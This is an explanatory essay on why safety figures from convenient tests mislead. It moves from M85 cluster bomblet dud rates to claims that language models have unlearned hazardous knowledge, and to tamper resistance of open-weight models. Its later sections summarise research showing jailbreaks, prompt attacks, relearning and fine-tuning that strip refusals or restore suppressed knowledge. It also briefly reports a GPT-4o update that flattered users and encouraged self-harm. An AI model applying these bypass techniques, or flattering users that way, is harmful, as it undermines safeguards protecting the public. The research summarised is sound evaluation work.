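*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early enthusiasts expected mirror organisms to be contained by their nature, since they would not interact with the rest of life. Many experts now fear the opposite, because immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to stop a mirror bacterium even if it made no toxins. The review *Microbial Primer* concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures could currently reduce the risk of creating one to an acceptable level. *Synthetic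 Mirror Bacteria as a Frontier for Chiral Synthetic Biology and Biocontainment* is more hopeful and lists several engineered safeguards, including a dependence on artificial nutrients much like that of chi-1776, but says they still need experimental testing.

The pessimists have the better case for now. A survival rate of one in 100 million was tolerable for K-12 because a survivor would have faced hardier competitors and working immune systems. A mirror bacterium that got past its safeguards might face much less resistance. Researchers also had decades of experience with K-12 before they relaxed the rules, but they would have to make a living mirror bacterium before they could study one.

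## Self-destructing cluster munitions

The first rules on genetic engineering required weakened bacteria to meet a numerical threshold in tests. In the 2000s, several governments wanted a similar threshold in a treaty on cluster munitions. Their proposal would have banned only weapons that left more than about 1 percent of their explosive charges unexploded, and manufacturers said the best models already left a smaller share than that.

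A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies value it because one round can hit many targets, including some whose exact position they do not know. But some bomblets fail to explode, and these duds can remain dangerous for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites a Red Cross estimate that 9 to 27 million duds remained in Laos after the American bombing of the 1960s and 1970s, and that they have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties.

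Even a low failure rate is serious because a single missile can carry hundreds of bomblets. Norwegian People's Aid, in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), compares two attacks of 500 missiles each, assuming that 10 percent of warheads or bomblets fail. The attack leaves 50 duds if each missile has one warhead, and 47,500 if each carries 950 bomblets. A bomblet is also small enough for a child to pick up, and according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, children made up nearly half of the casualties from cluster munition remnants in 2023.

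### A second chance to explode

Most bomblets have a single fuze that should set them off when they hit the ground. A self-destruct mechanism is a backup for when that fuze fails. Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet because older American types failed so often. Its backup is a slow-burning delay that should explode the bomblet a few seconds after it lands.

A single fault can disable both the M85's main fuze and its backup, because they share a detonator and neither works unless the bomblet has armed itself on the way down. If the two were independent and each failed 5 percent of the time, both would fail only once in 400.

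In February 2007 a group of countries led by Norway began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians". More than 90 countries eventually took part, and they had to decide which weapons that phrase covered. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes the proposed exemptions. Britain's draft would have banned only bomblets without a self-destruct or similar mechanism. Others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1 percent.

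In separate United Nations talks, Germany proposed a 1 percent limit on "dangerous" duds, meaning those that had fully armed. This was much looser than a 1 percent limit on all duds. If 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed, the failure rate is 7 percent but the dangerous dud rate is only 0.7 percent. Unarmed duds can also explode, which weakens the case for leaving them out of the limit. Norwegian defence researchers had expected them to be safe, but when they put 133 in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport, 32 exploded.

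Nobody seems to have derived the 1 percent figure from the harm that duds cause. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Landmine Action, who edited the M85 study, suspected that armies and manufacturers had chosen the lowest rate they could reach in tests, though he offered no direct evidence for this. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption had as weak a basis as the 1 percent figure.

### What manufacturers and armies measured

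The M85 became the test case because experts widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available. It was also the only self-destructing type with a documented combat record. Most sources gave it a failure rate below 1 percent, and its manufacturer quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent. British forces fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and commanders assumed that 0.74 percent would fail. In 2004 Norway told other governments that it would accept no more than 1 percent from any bomblet, whatever the weather or terrain.

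Later tests found higher failure rates. In 2005 the British Army tested its M85s on a Norwegian range and 2.3 percent failed. In a test of Norway's own stock, 2.04 percent failed. After the Norwegian media reported these figures, the defence minister ordered a larger trial, which took place in 2006. Of 9,408 M85s, 104 failed, or 1.11 percent.

Even this trial, the most comprehensive Norway had ever run on cluster munitions, could not establish whether the stock met the limit. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, a test of that size would leave 94 duds on average, and chance would typically shift the count by about 10 in either direction. The manufacturer's much lower figure would be even harder to confirm. By the study's calculation, supporting a rate of 0.06 percent with 95 percent confidence would require testing 4,992 bomblets without a single armed dud.

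### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

Reports from Iraq had already raised doubts about the M85. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which would mean a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent, but clearance teams there had not kept systematic records.

Researchers had a better opportunity to study the M85 after the war between Israel and Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, mostly older American types without self-destruct mechanisms, but also some M85s. Colin King, a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, studied the M85 sites with Ove Dullum of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid.

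Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers used what the shells left behind to help estimate how many had opened over a site. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets and left a casing, a base and often a crater. Clearance teams searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil for duds. The researchers confirmed 19 M85 sites, analysed six in detail and calculated a failure rate for the three where they could establish the number of shells.

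| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, the three sites had 42 duds from 392 bomblets. A failure rate of 1 percent would have left about four.

These figures leave out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds, and counting them would raise the site's failure rate to 25 percent. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of the bomblet, but the people living nearby had to deal with all 49 duds. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata.

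### Why the test range gave lower figures

The Norwegian army tested its bomblets on a field of sand and hard gravel. Hard ground sets off the impact fuze reliably, so the backup self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed. Of the 9,304 bomblets that exploded in 2006, only 26 were set off by the self-destruct mechanism. It failed in nine other bomblets, so the trial of 9,408 bomblets tested only 35 self-destruct mechanisms, about a quarter of which did not work.

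Without any self-destruct mechanism, the failure rate would have been 1.38 percent instead of 1.11 percent. The low failure rate that governments cited in favour of self-destruction was due almost entirely to the ordinary fuze and the gravel.

Test crews also avoid many of the problems of combat, such as tired gunners, bad storage and thick vegetation. Failure rates also depend on the propellant charge. At the Norwegian range, 0.92 percent of bomblets failed with a weaker charge and 1.47 percent with a stronger one, because a stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on its contents. Israel has guns that can use an even stronger charge, though the researchers did not know which charge it had used in Lebanon.

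None of this fully explains the roughly tenfold gap, because Lebanon was a fairly easy battlefield. The ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and trained crews fired well-kept ammunition without coming under fire. King and colleagues concluded that the M85 would do worse elsewhere.

Age may have mattered more than the study suggests. The bomblets used in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were several years older than those in the Norwegian trial. The study considers this unlikely to have had much effect, but it also quotes a US Army specialist's warning that burning delays are very sensitive to ageing. About half the duds from shells that opened normally in Lebanon had armed fully, compared with fewer than one in ten in the Norwegian trial. Many of the Lebanon bomblets had therefore reached the point where either system should have set them off, but neither did. Deteriorating explosive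 parts would fit that pattern, though the numbers are small.

### Objections to the field figures

The Lebanese sites were not a random sample. Clearance organisations reported places where someone had found duds, so the study would have missed any strike in which every bomblet exploded. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which can be roughly estimated. If each bomblet has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, a shell with 49 bomblets leaves no duds about 61 percent of the time. Counting only the shells that leave at least one dud would raise the apparent failure rate to about 2.6 percent, still far below what the teams found. The bias would be larger if failures cluster in bad batches, and three sites with at most eight shells are too few to rule that out.

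At another site, the clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated that only 1.5 to 3 percent had failed, but it had visited only briefly and expected a full search to find more duds. Some countries, notably Switzerland, argued that they had modified their M85s. King and colleagues replied that minor design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

The study's backers also had an interest in the result. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while Norway was leading the treaty talks, and Norwegian People's Aid firmly supports the ban. But Norway also had a reason to hope the M85 would do well, because cluster munitions made up 40 percent of its artillery ammunition.

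The 10 percent figure covers a few sites, and the researchers said they were not trying to find an average for Lebanon. Their evidence that the M85 missed the 1 percent standard by a wide margin is much stronger. They also found that the M85 failed significantly less often than the older American bomblets, though they could not tell how much of the improvement came from self-destruction rather than better manufacturing. The 1 percent claim was roughly true on a gravel range, but some governments wanted to apply it to every battlefield.

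### How the treaty defined its exceptions

In May 2008 the negotiators agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which contains no failure-rate test. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Apart from such things as smoke, flares and air-defence munitions, it exempts a weapon only if it has "all of the following characteristics", in the words of the treaty text published by the United Nations. The Government of Canada lists the same features in its own law:

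- The weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An M85 shell does not come close to qualifying. It holds 49 bomblets of about 300 grams each. The bomblets cannot detect a target, and their self-destruct mechanism is a burning delay.

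An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. Checking that the electronics work still requires tests, and the treaty sets no limit on how often the electronics may fail. But limiting the number of submunitions reduces the damage from failures. At a failure rate of 10 percent, a weapon with nine submunitions would leave fewer than one dud on average, an M85 shell about five, and a full salvo from one common American rocket launcher more than 770. A mistaken claim about reliability therefore matters much less under the exemption.

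Norwegian People's Aid says the M85 study informed the negotiations. This is plausible, although the organization helped produce the study. The negotiators' task was also easier because several major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India, did not take part. The separate United Nations talks ended in 2011 without an agreement.

### The American 1 percent rule

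The United States chose the approach that the treaty's negotiators had rejected. Weeks after they finished, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy requiring 99 percent of bomblets to explode, according to the Defense Department's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008). From 2019, the policy would allow American forces to use only weapons that met this standard, a requirement the Congressional Research Service describes as "unwaiverable". Until then, commanders had to approve any use of less reliable types.

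On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline, which was thirteen months away. Commanders could still use the older weapons in extreme situations, and the military would keep them until it had enough better ones. New purchases had to either meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" to reduce the risk from duds.

*DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* reports that Pentagon spokesman Tom Crosson told Inside Defense that giving up the existing stock would have created "a critical capability gap". *Pentagon puts off planned ban on use of cluster bombs*, a news report from the time, also cites him as saying that the military had been unable to produce weapons with failure rates of 1 percent or less. The US government, with its enormous resources, had tried for nine years without meeting the standard that others had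 proposed as the basis for a treaty.

The United States has since resumed buying these weapons. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with an Israeli state-owned company for a new cluster shell, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. It also announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025).

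### The treaty under pressure

The convention now has 112 parties. The latest, Vanuatu, joined in March 2026, a year after Lithuania became the first country to leave. At least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's withdrawal, and the ICRC said that no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before.

Lithuania's withdrawal revived the argument about self-destruction. Norwegian People's Aid cites Lithuania's formal notice as an example of recent claims that improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns". In response, the organisation reissued the M85 study in September 2025, arguing that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. A newer design might well do better than the M85, but a manufacturer's results from a hard, flat test range would not be enough to show it.

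Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the treaty since its adoption. Countries outside the treaty have used them often, including Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In July 2026, a draft action plan from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) acknowledged that the withdrawal from the treaty and the new transfers and use of these weapons challenge the treaty's norms.

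Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, and civilians made up 87 percent of those whose status was known. Some of the casualties came from attacks and others from duds left behind. Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism could have prevented only the casualties from duds.

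## Claims that AI models have unlearned dangerous knowledge

Claims that an AI model has unlearned dangerous knowledge are based on tests under convenient conditions, usually multiple-choice exams, as were the low failure rates quoted for the M85 submunition.

Developers train chatbots on enormous collections of text, some of which could help a person make a weapon or break into computers. They usually then train the model to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusals. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge. If it worked completely, a successful jailbreak would produce nothing useful. Developers could also leave the material out of the training data, but that does not help with a model they have already trained.

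### How unlearning works

A developer needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still be able to do. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants. Unlearning adds two losses together:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The forget loss is low when the model handles the forget set badly, and the retain loss is low when it handles the retain set as before. The weight α sets the balance between them. If α is too small, the model may lose the ability to write sensible sentences, but if it is too large, the model barely changes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, settled by trial on 5,000 for one model and 7 for another.

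Methods differ mainly in the first loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to produce the text in the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as examples of bad answers. Li and colleagues' method, now known as RMU, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. RMU pushes the activations towards a meaningless target for text in the forget set and keeps them close to their original values for other text.

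### Three meanings of success

"The model has unlearned this" can mean three things:

1. The model does not give the information when someone asks for it directly.
2. Nobody can easily get the model to give it.
3. The model's weights no longer contain it.

A set of questions can test the first claim. The second needs independent adversarial testing, with a stated limit on the attacker's access and effort. The third is the hardest to support, because failing to find the knowledge in the weights does not prove that it is absent.

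Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use a similar three-level scale in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. At the highest level, the model matches one that never trained on the data it was meant to forget. They consider this the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, though suppressing the output may be enough to stop a chatbot from reciting a copyrighted novel. They conclude that none of the methods they surveyed reaches the highest level.

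### The WMDP benchmark

In March 2024 Li and colleagues, a large team led from the Center for AI Safety, published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge related to the most dangerous facts, because publishing questions about the facts themselves would have helped people who want to cause harm. The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and found that models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Later studies use a smaller version, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts at about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

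The first results looked impressive. RMU, which the original paper called CUT, lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chatbot, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. The three older methods in the comparison either lowered the hazardous-knowledge scores much less or badly damaged the model. The team reported that RMU did some damage too, lowering Zephyr's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4 to 22.9 percent.

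Li and colleagues wrote that unlearned models, even after a jailbreak, "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users". When they tried to recover leftover knowledge from the model's activations, they did only slightly better than chance. They also tried an automated jailbreak on a larger model. It worked on the original version in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. But the jailbreak test used only two questions, one from each of two subjects.

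The same paper said that the team intended unlearning for models that a company serves through its own systems. When the team trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, the model's score recovered, and the paper warned that anyone with a model's weights could put the knowledge back. It also said that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety". The abstract leaves out these limits, much as Hafstad's summary left out the ceiling on quantities of uranium.

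### What a score of 25 percent means

Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing gets 25 percent right on average, or about 318 of the 1,273 biology questions. Luck would typically move that count by about 15 in either direction. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the published RMU version of Zephyr scored 29.9 percent, or about 381 correct answers. That is close to guessing, but luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

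Suppose the score had been exactly 25 percent. A model that had never seen any biology would get that score, but so would a model whose weights still held every answer, if unlearning had scrambled only the last step, in which it chooses between A, B, C and D. A fall to 25 percent therefore shows that the model does not give the answer to this kind of question, which is the first meaning of success, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone.

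A score far below 25 percent would be evidence that the model still had the knowledge, because a model has to recognize the right answers to avoid them consistently.

### What the retests found

Łucki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, published their retest six months after the WMDP paper. They had full access to the models' weights, which made the test harder than the one RMU was designed to pass. Training an unlearned model on virology papers might raise its virology score by teaching it the subject again, rather than by recovering knowledge that had remained. To rule this out, they relied mainly on attacks that left the weights unchanged or used training material with little connection to the unlearned subject.

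In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether models still held the facts they were supposed to have unlearned. They split those facts into two groups, retrained the model on one, and tested it on the other. The facts in the second group could not be inferred from the first, so the retraining could not have taught them to the model. Current unlearning methods failed this test badly, and models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy.

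In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on two models by changing only the prompt. The table shows some of their biology scores next to those of Łucki and colleagues, whose retest figures come from attacks that changed the model little or not at all. "Refusal training" is the ordinary safety training that Łucki and colleagues included for comparison.

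| Study and model | Method | Original score | After treatment | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Refusal training | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.3% |
| Diamant and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 65.9% | 31.7% | 36.4% |
| Diamant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | RMU | 69.1% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
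| Diamant and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 69.1% | 26.1% | 60.1% |

All three models that Łucki and colleagues treated recovered fully after more training on harmless text. Refusal training had lowered the score as much as unlearning did, and RMU's effect was no harder to undo. Unlearning's one advantage was that answers were harder to read from the model's intermediate layers, where the researchers scored 48.2 percent after refusal training but only 31.8 percent after RMU.

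The two studies differ on how well RMU resists hostile prompts. Łucki and colleagues raised Zephyr's score to 53.9 percent with prompts alone. Diamant and colleagues reached only 36.4 percent, even though they included a version of the same attack. The two teams may have used differently trained copies of the model. The higher figure should count for more, since a failed attack may only reflect the attacker's limits.

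RMU's good results on Llama-3-8B also came with a large loss of harmless knowledge. The model's general knowledge score fell from 60.1 to 40.2 percent, and its score on 100 safe questions close to the forbidden biology fell from 100 to 26 percent. When Diamant and colleagues used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge instead, the general score fell to 23.0 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Nobody could get dangerous answers out of the model after RMU, but this is unsurprising because it could hardly answer other questions either. Zephyr kept nearly all of its general score but lost about half of its score on the safe biology questions. An AI model wrote those questions and no human expert checked them, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

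Li and colleagues' narrow claim, that RMU brings scores on direct questions close to chance, has held up. The broader claim, that a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge, gave false reassurance. It was probably wrong from the start, since the published model still contained most of the knowledge it had supposedly lost. Li and colleagues' release of their models and code helped outsiders expose the error within six months.

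### Why the scores mislead

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examined the internals of models before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. It used scientific abstracts and computer code instead of dangerous material. One experiment applied gradient ascent a hundred times in a row, each time to new material. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 percent on the retain set. Brief retraining on the forget set raised the scores to 80.0 and 65.0 percent.

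Xu and colleagues argue that a small change near a model's output can greatly alter which word it picks while leaving the earlier layers almost unchanged, so the score collapses even though the model still contains the information needed to produce the answer. Stronger unlearning did cause permanent loss, but it also destroyed the rest of the model's abilities. In their main experiments, they never permanently erased the target while sparing everything else.

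Xu and colleagues came closer to lasting unlearning with a method that changes only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and rose to only 31.5 percent after retraining, while accuracy on the retain set fell 12 points overall. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because they retrained that model only on unrelated text. In their earlier experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

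Some supposedly unlearned knowledge comes back without a technical attack. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested models in ordinary conversation. After unlearning with a form of negative preference optimization (NPO), Llama-3-8B answered 25.4 percent of the biology questions correctly at first and 52.8 percent after a follow-up turn that gave no information about the correct answer. The model's score before unlearning hardly changed between turns, so a second chance to answer does not by itself explain the rise.

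RMU stayed at about 27 percent in that test, but Pan and Wang doubt that this reflects deeper erasure. When they told the original model that it was wrong, it almost always changed its answer. The RMU model did so only 18 percent of the time, which suggests that it had become less responsive in general.

In one test in Pan and Wang's study, a model that answered a question wrongly got a second try and could not repeat its first choice. Guessing gets 25 percent right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75 percent on the second, for a total of 50 percent. Some unlearned models scored about 70 percent, which is well above chance, but by a smaller margin than the same score would be on a test with only one try.

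Direct questions can also miss knowledge that a model retains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more knowledge than simple ones did. Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) made a small model comply with open-ended hazardous requests 91.4 percent less often, but the model's score on the multiple-choice cybersecurity test fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. The model had mostly learned to refuse. An inspector who saw only one of these results would conclude either that the method had worked or that it had done nothing, depending on the test.

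Researchers still use the simple score. In November, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) described lower WMDP accuracy as "stronger forgetting" and presented a result close to chance as a success.

### The dispute over the word

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that much of this research should not be called unlearning. The term originally referred to deleting specific data, for instance because a person had asked a company to remove their records. Unlearning in this sense succeeds if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the rest of the training data.

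WMDP specifies a subject to suppress rather than a set of documents to delete, so it does not fit this definition. Someone has to decide where the subject ends, for example whether a model that must not help with bombs may still teach general chemistry. Yoon and colleagues see that as a policy choice, and would call the result suppression, editing or obfuscation, depending on the method. They object that using the label "unlearning" for both these methods and deletion lets researchers promise deletion and then show only that the model stopped answering.

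Yoon and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. One is that many products only need to prevent users from getting the information, which they accept as a worthwhile goal under another name. Another is that retraining a leading model just to provide a comparison would be extremely expensive. They suggest using the best available substitute and saying so. They would also keep "unlearning" as a general term if authors add a qualifier and say exactly what they guarantee.

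Yoon and colleagues are right that "unlearned" suggests more than the tests show, and an official who reads it will probably assume the third meaning. But their definition would not make a good safety rule either. As they acknowledge, a model trained without F may still give the forbidden answer if the same facts appear elsewhere in D. Such a model could pass their test and still be dangerous. A rule for weapons knowledge would do better to specify what the model must not be able to do, who will try to make it do so, and with what access.

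### Sturdier methods in 2026

Several new methods hold up better when someone trains the model further. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the observation that a model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Existing methods mostly change the few dominant directions, which further training quickly restores. Their method concentrates the changes in the minor ones. They estimate how much of a change further training will reverse as

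recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along a direction, T is the amount of further training and c is a constant. Suppose a certain amount of training reverses 95 percent of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only about 3 percent. It also implies that a hundred times as much training would reverse 95 percent there too, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that training gives unreliable guidance along minor directions. The formula is an approximation, but it suggests that the protection depends on the attacker's budget.

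Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, instead delete individual weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The table compares the WMDP results from both studies with RMU's under the same conditions.

| Study and subject | Original score | After unlearning | After further training | RMU after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, biology | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
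| Xiao and colleagues, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, cybersecurity | 58.3% | 42.9% | 41.7% | 55.2% |

Xiao and colleagues have the stronger result. Their figures come from a version that combines the new method with two earlier techniques, and the model's general knowledge score hardly fell. They used Deeb and Roger's demanding split, which trains the model on some facts and tests it on others. Chen and colleagues' model resisted further training, but it still answered far more cybersecurity questions correctly than it would have by guessing, and its general score had dropped from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. On WMDP, Chen and colleagues tried only further training on harmless text, which is a milder test.

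*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) adds a protective step to NPO. After further training on a small sample of the forget set, a Zephyr model with this step answered 36 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 63 percent for one without it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports better resistance than older methods, though not as good as training without the data. However, it tested this on facts about fictitious authors, which researchers must first teach the model. Deeb and Roger found that tests on such recently added facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

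In all four cases, the people who designed the method also ran the tests, as with the Los Alamos team's "anti-evidence" seals. The tests focused on whether the unlearning survived further training. Xiao and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work, along with the compression that people use to run models on cheaper computers. They warn that users may "over-trust unlearning as a complete safety guarantee" and call for independent audits. The models were also small (at most 14 billion weights in the two studies in the table), so the results may not hold for the most capable models. RMU also did well in its designers' tests before a hostile retest exposed its weakness, and the new methods have not yet had a retest of that kind.

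### Where unlearning is still useful

Unlearning is easiest to justify for the use Li and colleagues first proposed, in models that a company serves only through its own systems. Users can then send prompts but cannot change the weights or read the activations, so they cannot carry out the most successful attacks on RMU. The company can also watch for misuse. Unlearning gives it a second barrier behind refusal training, and a partly effective barrier has some value when the company can repair it.

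Li and colleagues also suggested serving two versions of a model. The public would get the unlearned version, while virologists, security testers and other approved users could get the original after the company had checked their identity and purpose. This would reduce the harm to legitimate research, which the drop in virology scores shows is real. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, and this fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. Li and colleagues proposed applying unlearning again after the customer's training and before anyone used the resulting model.

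Even in this setting, unlearning has alternatives. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, distinguishes methods that change a model's weights from those that act while the model is running, such as by altering a dangerous prompt before the model processes it. Methods of the second kind leave the knowledge in place but better preserve general ability. Łucki and colleagues mention one such filter that outperformed RMU, though they do not count it as unlearning. A company that controls its own servers may therefore get as much protection from a filter as from unlearning, with less damage to the model's general ability.

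Li and colleagues thought unlearning was most promising in biology, because some knowledge there, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little use in medicine or defence. In cybersecurity, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

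## Open-weight models built to resist tampering

Many developers publish their models' weights, so researchers have looked for safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such deliberate changes.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not withdraw because downloaded copies keep working whatever the company does. People download it more than 3 million times a month.

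A company that hosts its own model can also screen questions and answers with separate programs, check who its customers are and watch for misuse. Someone running an open-weight model can switch the screening off, and the developer cannot see how they use the model. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, which an attacker can also change. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

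Open release lets outsiders study a model closely and spreads control of the technology beyond a few companies, and Casper and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep their weights private. But they accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can at best make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". A claim that a model resists tampering therefore means little without a figure for how much effort an attacker would need.

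### Rehearsing the attack

A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a method that tries to make them last. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. Each round of training has three parts:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.
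2. Measure how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave it more inclined to refuse.

As in unlearning, a second term protects the model's ordinary behaviour:

L = L_attacked + λ × L_retain

L_attacked is high when the attacked version gives harmful answers, L_retain is high when the original model handles harmless text badly, and λ sets the balance between them.

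SEAM, a method from 2025, adjusts a model's weights so that training it towards harmful answers should also make it worse at everything else. An attacker would then end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can't answer them well.

### Thousands of steps claimed, several hundred found

In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of steps a safeguard survives.

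According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have found that the best defences resist only several hundred. The size of this gap is approximate, because steps vary in how much data they use and how much they change the weights. But the gap is in the same direction as the M85's, which performed worse in Lebanon than on the test range.

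One problem is that designers choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues compared the designers' own evaluations of four well-known defences, including TAR, and found that no two shared a test. They built TamperBench to put every model through the same tests. It covers nine kinds of tampering, some of them accidental, since fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. For each model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging result.

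The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model complies with a harmful request and gives a specific, convincing answer. A modified model counts only if it keeps at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but are no longer useful. When the team removed the limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

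Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defences. After tampering, every model had a harm score above 0.74 without losing more ability than the test allowed. In a smaller experiment, two models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

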